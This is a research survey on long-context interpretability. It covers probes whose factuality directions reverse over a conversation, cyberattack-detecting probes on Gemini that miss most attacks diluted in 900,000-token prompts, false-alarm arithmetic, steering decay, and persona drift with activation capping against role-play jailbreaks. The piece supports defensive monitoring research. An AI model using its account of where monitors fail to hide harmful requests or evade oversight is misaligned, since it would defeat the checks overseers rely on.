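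Something other than a full memory must explain boundary effects in a transformer. The model may learn to change its representation at boundaries because the text changes there, which makes older details less useful for predicting the next word. Gernsbacher's theory is the easiest to apply to transformers because she attributes forgetting to structure rather than a lack of space. One could test it by placing a detail 40 tokens before a probe and putting an event boundary between them in half the texts. Her theory predicts that the probe will do worse in the texts with a boundary, while a theory based only on distance predicts no difference. Even if the probe failed, the model might still be able to retrieve the detail from its cache.

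A transformer looking back at earlier text also differs from a person rereading it, because the transformer can't revise the activations it has already computed. People at first read "man" in "The old man the boat" as a noun, but they can go back and reinterpret it as a verb. When a language model reaches "boat", its activations for "man" are already fixed, so the correct reading can affect only the activations that follow. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". Only the predictable codes related the subject, verb and object in a consistent way across both versions.

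Recurrent layers are closer to human memory, because they have to compress the past into a state of fixed size. If the theories apply to them, their forget gates should clear more of the state at the end of a sentence or event than in the middle. Qwen3-4B has only full attention, so its results can't test this prediction. Recording the gates of a hybrid model on the same stories would test it, and that model's attention layers would provide a comparison.

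## Reading a model's activations late in a conversation

A probe that works on short texts can fail on long ones in three ways, each with its own remedy. Suppose a linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b and raises an alarm when the score is above 0. On short texts, harmful requests score about +2 and harmless ones about −2. The table shows how these scores could change late in a conversation.

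| What goes wrong | Harmful text | Harmless text | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations shift, which adds 3 to every score | +5 | +1 | Raise the threshold to 3 |
| The direction changes its meaning | −2 | +2 | Train a new probe |
| Errors add up over many tokens | +2 | −2, with rare spikes above 0 | Combine the token scores differently |

### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*). They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They balanced the questions so that yes and no were correct equally often.

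They gave the model each question with both answers, as if it had replied yes in one copy and no in the other, and recorded the activation at the answer token. A logistic regression then learned to tell true answers from false ones on 90% of the questions, and its weights define the factuality direction. They kept the other 10% for choosing a layer and for testing. To follow the direction through a conversation, they calculated

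margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)],

where φ is the regression's raw score and the sum runs over all questions. The margin is positive if true answers score higher on average and negative if false answers do.

This measure distinguishes a change in what the direction represents from a shift in the scores. If context adds 3 to every score, the difference between the true and false answers' scores stays the same. A shift that affects only the yes answers also cancels over a set where yes is true half the time, because it raises the difference where yes is true and lowers it equally where yes is false. A negative margin therefore means that true and false answers have changed places along the direction.

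In a warm-up test, the user told the model that it was opposite day, and two sample questions with wrong answers followed. The margin dropped after the first turn and became negative over the next two. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also reversed. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the direction may have tracked whichever answer the model was supposed to give.

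To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the regression on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that the new direction had to score the truth higher even when the prompt called for the opposite. They then tested it on two conversations. One, published earlier, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed them as if it had.

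In both conversations, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's answers showed the same pattern.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
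| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

People disagree about whether a model has experiences, so "correct" on the consciousness questions means matching the researchers' answers. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and Gemma got all of them wrong after that conversation.

Length alone can't explain the reversals, since the general and topical questions followed exactly the same text. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin rose and fell with the side the model was playing, although the text only got longer. Adding a turn at the end of the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the topical margin a long way back, though not above zero.

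Explicit fiction, where the user asked for a story and the model wrote one, had a much weaker effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, even though the researchers asked for ten pages. Three short turns about opposite day had been enough to reverse the original direction. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had somewhat more effect, but still far less than the conversations. When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the margin changed in a similar way to when Gemma had not written them.

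Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations follow the role it is playing. If so, the direction may have had a stable meaning all along, such as "what this character would sincerely claim", and been mislabeled "factuality". This would fit the weak effect of stories, whose claims belong to the people in them rather than to the assistant. Either way, a monitor can score a false statement as true.

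The study covers only a few conversations, and the researchers don't know the mechanism. They also can't rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The opposite-day reversal also occurred in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the consciousness questions no better than chance to begin with, so the researchers couldn't test it on the conversation. In a separate experiment on Gemma, steering along a related direction after a conversation sometimes had the opposite of its usual effect.

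Learning the direction without labels didn't help. Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for directions that give consistent answers to yes/no questions, often got even general questions wrong after a conversation.

### Telling a reversal from a shift

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, studied a different property, whether a model has enough information to answer. They trained probes on single questions and applied them unchanged to 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one turn at a time. These conversations average only about four labelled user turns, so the study does not involve extremely long conversations.

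A probe's score is how often it ranks a state with missing information above one with enough, and guessing gives 0.5. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the old probes scored only 0.20 to 0.55. New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, so the information was still in the activations. But the direction separating the two kinds of state lay at 57 to 81 degrees from the space spanned by the single-question directions, which means that between about 30% (at 57 degrees) and 2% (at 81 degrees) of its squared length was within that space.

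A probe can score below 0.5 because its outputs shifted, even if the meaning didn't reverse. Late turns mostly have enough information and early turns mostly don't, so if a longer context raised the probe's output on every state, late states would get higher outputs than early ones and the probe would look reversed. Comparing only states at the same turn removes most of this effect, and the old probes then scored 0.51 to 0.79. That range may come from the earliest layers, where the probes worked best, so it doesn't show whether the meaning reversed. The margin that Lampinen and colleagues used is better evidence of a reversal because shifts cancel out of it.

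*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that the directions that most strongly promote words related to a concept also depend on context. In early layers, a direction taken from one context and used in another was on average less than a tenth as aligned with the concept as the second context's own best direction.

Activations also shift between speakers. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that SAEs trained only on an assistant's turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much reconstruction error on the user's turns. In the deepest layer tested, the error was 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns. Training on both speakers cut the error on user turns to 0.101 without raising the error on assistant turns. More varied training data can therefore correct for this kind of shift, at least when researchers know which kinds of text to include.

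### Probes on inputs of 900,000 tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on far longer texts. The probes read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts, which combined a short request with whole code repositories, averaged over 900,000.

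The researchers avoided long training prompts because the activations don't all fit in the training hardware's memory. The one probe they did train on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, which dilutes a short request in a long prompt. Suppose the 500 tokens of a harmful request score +3 and all others score −1. The average is +1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but −0.998 in one of 900,000. An attention probe instead takes a weighted average, applying a softmax to learned attention scores to set the weights. For the request to receive half of the total weight, its tokens can have the same attention score as the others at 1,000 tokens, but their score must be about 7.5 higher at 900,000. Training a probe without long prompts does not push it to learn such a large difference.

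Kramár and colleagues tried several ways around this:

- A moving average follows the linear probe's score from token to token, and the probe reports its highest value.
- MultiMax has several heads, each of which takes its highest value at any token, and adds these values up.
- The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest of these averages.
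- AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, generated about 2,500 designs. The best one uses both the highest and the lowest values over all tokens.

| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
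| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The probes that average over the whole prompt missed nearly all long attacks, while those that take a maximum tended to flag harmless prompts. Because the type of error depends on how each probe combines its tokens, dilution and accumulated false alarms probably explain most of the failure. If the main cause were a general shift in the activations, we would expect most probes to err in the same direction. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe fires too often on long inputs, but in their results it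 flagged no long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the attacks.

The miss rate alone is misleading. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers had set its threshold on short prompts. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would probably then miss some attacks.

Rolling attention worked well at both lengths after training only on short prompts. The AlphaEvolve design is weaker evidence of generalisation from short to long prompts, because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates. The researchers trained each design 100 times and found no significant difference between the two.

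Better architecture did not make the probes reliable under the other changes between training and use. Rolling attention still missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as narratives. The attention probe trained on long prompts did no better, missing 29% of the multi-turn attacks. The moving average missed only 5% of them, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training set of 3,175 examples contained just 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a suitable architecture.

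They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt itself. The probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either had alone, although the error bars overlap. Another setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

### How false alarms add up

If a monitor raises an alarm whenever any token crosses a threshold, its false-alarm rate grows with the length of the text. With a rate of p per token and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

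P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1% over 1,000 tokens and 63% over 100,000. Keeping that chance at 1% over 100,000 tokens requires a per-token rate of about one in 10 million. If the scores of harmless tokens followed a normal distribution, this would mean raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10 million would take about 30 million independent harmless tokens with no false alarms.

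Real errors aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so false alarms tend to come in runs. False alarms also depend on the topic. For example, a conversation about network security may set off a cyberattack probe repeatedly. The table compares these cases at the same average rate of one false alarm per 100,000 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Independent errors | Errors in runs of 20 tokens | Errors only in 1% of conversations |
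|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 39% | 1.0% |

Correlation therefore reduces the share of conversations with a false alarm. But in the last column, all the alarms come from the same 1% of conversations, and nearly every long conversation on the sensitive topic triggers one.

The results of Kramár and colleagues suggest that correlation between errors matters. They built the long harmless prompts from the same kind of coding request as the short ones. If the short prompts had at most 10,000 tokens, the long ones were at least 90 times as long. With independent errors, the false-alarm rate would have risen from 1.01% to at least 60% for the linear probe with a moving average, and from 0.7% to at least 47% for rolling attention. The actual rates were 13.55% and 1.23%. For the 20-head MultiMax probe, the same calculation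 gives at least 64%, and the actual rate was 82%. The effect of length therefore differs too much between probes to calculate from results on short texts.

Smoothing the scores is another way to limit isolated errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Anthropic's Claude models that average the score over 16 tokens during training and use a moving average in operation, so that a spurious score on one token can't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. Averaging 16 independent errors cuts their standard deviation to a quarter. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 73%, so smoothing reduces errors that persist through a passage much less.

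Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on labels that apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with the same harmless words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that shared beginning. They therefore give more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, which lets it score the beginning as harmless without a penalty.

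In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. That flag rate is an average over queries of all lengths, and the offline tests of the probe stopped at 20,000 tokens.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) shows that when the score is a running average over everything generated so far, an error-free text may briefly cross the threshold near the start but then settles below it. This causes a false alarm if the monitor uses the highest value so far, but not if it uses the final value. However, a running average reacts more slowly as the text gets longer. After 100,000 tokens, the next 500 make up only 0.5% of the average, which is the same dilution that made the linear probe miss long attacks.

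### Describing a whole turn at once

An ordinary SAE with 128 active features per token produces 128,000 feature values for a reply of 1,000 tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reduces this to about 128 for a turn of any length by averaging the activations of all tokens in the turn and training an otherwise ordinary SAE on these averages. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

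They also tried two ways to keep the detail of individual tokens. In a nested SAE, a subset of the features is trained to reconstruct the average, while the full set reconstructs each token. A decoupled version trains one SAE on the average and another on each token's difference from it. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is the error from outputting only zeros.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
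|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, half the features for averages | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested, a quarter of the features for averages | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE is worse than useless on single tokens, and the per-token SAE is poor on averages. An average of activations evidently differs from a typical activation, so a tool has to learn to handle the shift that even this simple operation creates. The nested SAE handles both almost as well as the specialised SAEs.

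Averaging features over a turn keeps what is common to many tokens, such as topic and style, and discards details and their order. In one test, a language model had to pick out a turn from ten candidates using only descriptions of the features active in that turn. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the strongest per-token features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. But when the model judged which list of features described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons. This second result depends on how the model is prompted, since one prompt gave results no better than chance.

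For a monitor, averaging has the same weakness as the linear probe. A harmful passage of 10 tokens makes up only 1% of the average over a 1,000-token turn. Averaging also gives every token the same weight, although some hold more information than others. The paper cites earlier findings that full stops can summarise the sentence before them and that the last token of a name holds much of the model's information about the person or thing named. Attention sinks with large norms could also distort the average.

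The method still produced sensible features for two documents of 26,920 and 30,023 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example. For the first, a report on investing, it found macroeconomics features that the per-token SAE missed. The researchers picked these two documents by hand from about 50, so the results show that the method can work at this length but don't measure how often it does.

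They also used the features to trace which parts of a conversation led to a response. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and connects two nodes if the first contributes to the second. They estimated the strength of each link from gradients. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, analysed at four layers, turn-averaging cuts the number of nodes from 128,000 to about 5,000. In one 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive text, they traced the output back to features for attempts to override safety rules, while per-token features led back to unrelated concepts such as chemical names. This comparison covers only one conversation, and the researchers selected the links by hand.

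A more controlled test used a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and eight questions that each matched one paragraph. For all eight questions, the matching paragraph received a larger share of attribution than it did for a neutral request, but the increase was only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For the arithmetic question, the share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Turn-averaging made the graphs smaller but not clearly more accurate, since per-token features gave nearly the same increases.

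To check the links, the researchers altered features in 300 conversations of two, four and six turns and compared the effects with the predictions. The correlation fell as conversations got longer and was weakest for the turn-averaged features. Gradients capture only direct, proportional effects, and longer conversations probably contain more effects that are indirect or not proportional. Links in a graph of a very long conversation are therefore hypotheses to test by intervention. Turn-averaged features also have fixed directions, so the method would not detect a reversal like the one in the chakra conversation.

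### What a monitor has to check

The test conversations should be as long as those the monitor will be used on, and the false-alarm rate should be measured per conversation, not per token. With 1,000 harmless conversations and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Scoring the same harmless passage after different amounts of text would also show whether the scores shift with position.

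If they do, the developers can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths and each topic. This also helps where a topic keeps producing false alarms, but it needs a lot of data. Ten topics and five ranges of length make 50 groups, which at 1,000 conversations per group requires 50,000 conversations. No threshold can correct for a reversed direction, because harmless text then scores above harmful text.

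Detecting a reversal requires examples with known answers from the conversation's own topic. General questions would not be enough, since their margin stayed positive in both conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed. A monitor could copy the key-value cache at intervals, add a few yes/no questions on that topic to the copy, each with both answers, and calculate the margin without disturbing the conversation. The added questions might affect the model's role, so a good margin would not guarantee that the direction still works in the original conversation.

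If the margin is close to zero or negative, the monitor needs another source of evidence, such as a language model that reads the text. Retraining the probe on conversations may restore its accuracy, but the new probe should also do better than a simple text classifier. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, a classifier that used only word frequencies in the user's turns scored 0.79 when all states came from the same turn. The retrained probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, so using the activations improved the score very little.

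## Steering a model late in a conversation

Additive steering replaces an activation x with x + αs, where s is a unit vector and α sets the size of the push. Later layers respond mostly to an activation's direction, so the effect of steering depends mostly on how far the push turns the activation. The same push turns a short activation further than a long one.

### How far a push turns an activation

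Aparin and Gaintseva split an activation into its norm r and its alignment c with the steering direction, which is the cosine of the angle between the two:

x = r(c·s + √(1 − c²)·v),

where v is the direction of the part of x perpendicular to s. After the push, the part along s has length rc + α, and the perpendicular part still has length r√(1 − c²). The new alignment is therefore

γ = (rc + α) / √((rc + α)² + r²(1 − c²)).

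Solving for α gives the push needed to reach a chosen alignment:

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

The push needed to reach a given alignment is proportional to the activation's norm. If an activation has norm 100 and no initial alignment, a push of about 31 raises its alignment to 0.3. The table shows the effect of the same push on other activations.

| Norm | Alignment before | Alignment after |
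|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 120 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1,400, as at a sink token | 0 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 100 | −0.1 | 0.21 |

The norms of generated tokens in Qwen2.5-7B vary by about 11%, and a change of one standard deviation would move the resulting alignment only from 0.30 to 0.27 or 0.33. Modest differences in initial alignment have a larger effect, as the last two rows of the table show. If a conversation gradually moves towards or away from the steered concept, a steering vector of fixed size will overshoot or undershoot the intended alignment even if the norm stays constant.

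Some methods set α to a fixed fraction of each activation's own norm, which removes the dependence on r. With a fraction of 0.31 and no initial alignment, the result is 0.30 at any norm. A fixed push barely affects the sink token, but a proportional one turns it as far as any other token, which could disturb the heads that rely on its distinctive direction.

### Fluency fails before the concept does

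Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models and four datasets, and found that these concepts depend almost entirely on the direction of the activations. Scaling every activation to a norm of one changed a probe's accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%.

The norm still affected how well the steered models wrote. In a second experiment, the researchers rotated each activation to a target alignment and then either kept its original norm or increased it by 20%. They compared the steered and unsteered models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, and measured how much steering improved the intended behaviour.

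| Target alignment | Perplexity ratio, original norm | Perplexity ratio, norm × 1.2 | Gain in behaviour, original norm | Gain in behaviour, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |

Raising the alignment from 0.3 to 0.5 hardly improved the behaviour but more than quadrupled perplexity. If steering that worked early in a conversation becomes too strong later, the first sign will probably be worse writing.

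A larger norm could help because it lets an activation represent more, as Aparin and Gaintseva guess. Forcing a strong concept into a vector of fixed length would then crowd out other information. Rotating an activation from no alignment to 0.7 at constant norm shrinks its perpendicular part to 71% of its original length. Plain addition leaves that part intact and lengthens the whole vector by 40%. When addition reached the same alignment at every token, it kept perplexity much lower than rotation did.

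The researchers did not test this idea of capacity directly, and one of their results fits it poorly. When they gave every token the same fixed push, restoring the original norm afterwards made little difference to perplexity. Another possible explanation is that although making a vector 20% longer doesn't change what the next layer computes, the later layers' outputs, which the model computes from a distorted activation, then make up a smaller share of the residual stream.

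### How an edit reaches later tokens

Steering an activation affects later words as well as the next one, because the layers above the edit use the activation to compute the keys and values that go into the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that small edits can compound across layers and time steps until the model is oversteered. It proposes instead altering the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and making no further edits.

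If the vector is added at a single layer, however, the effects of the edits can compound only to a limited extent within the network. The activation entering the steered layer comes from lower layers, which the edits do not change, so for a given text it is the same whether or not earlier tokens were steered. An edit can affect later tokens only through attention in higher layers, and each step from one token to another moves its effect up a layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so the effect of an edit at layer 21 can make only about 15 such steps, however long the text is.

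The growing number of edited tokens in the cache also matters less than their share of it, because attention averages over tokens instead of adding them up. If each user message has 30 tokens and each steered reply has 300, that share rises only from 83% when the second reply begins to 90% when the twentieth begins.

Steering's effect through the generated text has no such limit. A steered model may write a phrase, process it through all its layers, and become more likely to write it again. This loop can continue for as long as the conversation does, even if someone rebuilds the cache without the edits.

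Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the cache's contribution separately. His method steers Qwen3-1.7B away from expressing doubt about its own reasoning by adding a vector with the same norm as the activation at each paragraph break. He took 789 answers written under steering, 1.93 million tokens in total, and ran each through the model twice, with and without the edits. Because the text was identical in both runs, any difference in the probabilities came from the edits.

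About 1% of the tokens came directly after an edit, and their probabilities changed by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which the edits could reach only through the cache, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. The cached edits therefore had little effect on later tokens. But nearly all of the cache was unedited, so this result may not hold for methods that steer at every token.

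### Steering over many turns

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested several methods of steering Qwen3-8B to bring up a given concept, such as islands or textures. In conversations of 20 turns, with up to 300 tokens per reply, they steered each generated token by a fraction of its own norm and kept the edited cache throughout. A language model judged whether each reply contained the concept and whether it was fluent.

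One method was contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between two average activations. The researchers' own method, contrastive covariance steering, starts from a similar difference but keeps only the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. This is meant to remove incidental topics and styles from the steering vector. Another method, Linear-AcT, rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activation.

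| Method | Has the concept, first → last turns | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

CAA's effect on the concept did not fade. Its combined score fell because the replies turned into repetitive loops. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but mentioned the concept less often.

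Xenos and colleagues chose each method's strength by its score on the first turn, when only 65% of CAA's replies were fluent. CAA was therefore already close to breaking down, and weaker steering might have lasted longer. The sample is also small, at 30 conversations per method. A score of 80% from 30 independent conversations has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the final lead over the system prompt, 80% to 71%, is uncertain.

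*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also found repetition. One method it tested kept the activations of Llama-3.3-70B equally far along the steering direction in every turn. In one of two settings, the share of repeated four-token or four-word sequences within a reply still rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9. In the other setting, it stayed below 5%. The rise probably came from the text building up in the context, since the displacement of the activations was constant.

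Such a collapse depends on the steering direction and the model, not only on the length of the conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered models between pairs of opposing values in conversations. Steering towards security with CAA produced endless repetition, while steering towards self-direction left the replies fluent. For universalism and power, the direction that caused the collapse differed between Qwen and the Llama models. A vector that keeps replies fluent over many turns in one direction or one model therefore has to be tested again in the other direction or in another model.

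In *DIAL* (2026), the steered concept itself faded. DIAL trains a small network that takes the instruction, the current activation and the 16 most recent steered activations as input, and outputs a direction u and a threshold τ for each token. If the activation's projection onto u is below τ, DIAL adds just enough of u to reach τ, then adjusts the norm.

In ten-turn conversations, DIAL's score for expressing the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.55 in the first turn to 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. The score for a prompt given only in the first turn fell faster, from 1.44 to 0.64 and then 0.20. DIAL scored 0.65 higher on average when it received the later requests outside a conversation, so the decline was not simply due to those requests being harder.

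The researchers had originally trained DIAL only on single requests. When they put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests, its overall score, which also covers fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns. The original version scored 0.75 by turn 10. Most of the fading therefore seems to come from contexts unlike those in training, which more varied training can fix. The extra training increased training compute from about 4 to 12 GPU-hours. Repeating the prompt in every turn also worked, giving a concept score of 1.27 at turn 10, or 1.62 when combined with DIAL.

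Vitenko found that the effect of steering did not fade within a single long answer. Of the 31st to 50th paragraphs, 47% began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait" without steering, and none did with it. When a random vector of the same length was added in the same places, the share was 43%. Steering did not increase repetition.

| Test | Length | Where the edits are | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
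| Xenos and colleagues, CAA | 20 turns | Every generated token | Fluency collapsed, concept held |
| *DIAL*, original training | 10 turns | Tokens below the threshold | Concept faded |
| *DIAL*, long-context training | 10 turns | Tokens below the threshold | Little decline |
| Vitenko | One answer, up to 50 paragraphs | Paragraph breaks | No fading |

These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Vitenko looked for doubt at the start of a paragraph, directly after a new edit. His result shows that a new edit still works late in an answer, but not that the effect of an earlier edit lasts. The count also covers only English expressions of doubt. A monitor that tracked only the words "Wait" and "But" would have missed two side effects. On hard problems, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers, and accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to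 7 percentage points in the models tested.

The spacing of the edits could also explain part of the difference. The edits were applied only at paragraph breaks, which made up 3% to 5% of tokens in this test, so the model could recover while writing the text between them. Also, within a single answer, no new user messages can change the topic or the role the model is playing.

A direct comparison would use one model, one vector and the same conversations, and apply the edits either at every token or only at paragraph breaks. In half of the runs, the researchers would rebuild the cache before each reply by running the earlier text through the model without steering. Fluency would recover in those runs if the cached edits had caused the collapse, but not if the earlier text had. Scoring fluency separately from how strongly the concept appears would show whether steering was fading or becoming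 too strong.

### When the same vector has the opposite effect

Controlling the alignment precisely doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, because the meaning of a direction can change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B with a direction they fitted to the activation just before a yes/no answer. With no earlier conversation, pushing along this direction made the model more likely to answer yes, as intended. After the conversation about chakras, the same push made it more likely to answer no to questions on that topic. After the conversation about consciousness, the push still made yes more likely.

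Adding a small push αs to the activation changes the model's preference for yes over no by about α(g·s), where g describes how this preference responds to small changes in the activation. The later layers and the context determine g, so it can change while s stays fixed. If g·s goes from 0.02 to −0.02, a push with α = 31 changes the preference by about −0.6 instead of +0.6. Normalising the push can't correct the wrong sign, and a stronger push makes the error larger.

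The experiment shows that steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another. It does not show that the factuality direction used for the probes reverses its effect on behaviour, because that direction came from a different token, after the answer. Developers could check the steering with test questions on a copy of the cache, which can also reveal a reversed probe. They could steer the copy in both directions and turn the steering off if the answers moved the wrong way.

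### Persona drift and activation capping

The methods so far push the activations by a constant amount or by an amount chosen for each token to reach a target. Another approach is to intervene only when the activations leave their normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *The Assistant Axis* to address persona drift, in which a chatbot gradually stops behaving like the assistant its developers trained.

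Researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a ghost, a consultant or a bard. The assistant axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation when it plays the roles. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual persona.

The researchers measured drift by having other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed within their normal range when helping with code or writing. They moved much further towards the role-playing end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

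The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position. The figures alone don't establish this, because the message also reflects how far the conversation has gone. A user who has spent ten turns discussing a model's supposed awakening writes differently from one who has just started. Sending the same message after different conversations would separate the effect of the message from that of the earlier conversation.

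One of their examples shows that drift can reverse. A user told Qwen to play a broker of illegal information, which moved it far from the assistant end. After a series of ordinary practical questions, Qwen returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This reversal is hard to explain if drift comes from a load that only grows with the length of the conversation.

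Drift is only loosely related to harmful behaviour. The researchers gave models a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The model's position after the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

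Activation capping prevents the projection from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the activation and v is the assistant axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 30 and the projection is 20, the formula adds 10v. If the projection is 35, it changes nothing. This is the same one-sided push that DIAL uses, but with a fixed direction and threshold.

The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network. They reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time in the models studied, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%.

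The researchers chose these settings from many combinations of layers and thresholds using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant, so a cap could make a model worse at these legitimate requests, and the benchmarks don't test creative writing. The best threshold was close to the assistant's average projection, so capping must also alter many activations in ordinary replies.

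The evidence on capping in long conversations consists of a few examples. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations in which an uncapped model had encouraged delusions, isolation or suicidal thoughts. With capping, Qwen no longer endorsed a user's belief that they had awakened it, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress. The replays kept the user's messages the same, but a real user would have reacted to the different replies. Nobody seems to have published tests of capping over hundreds of turns.

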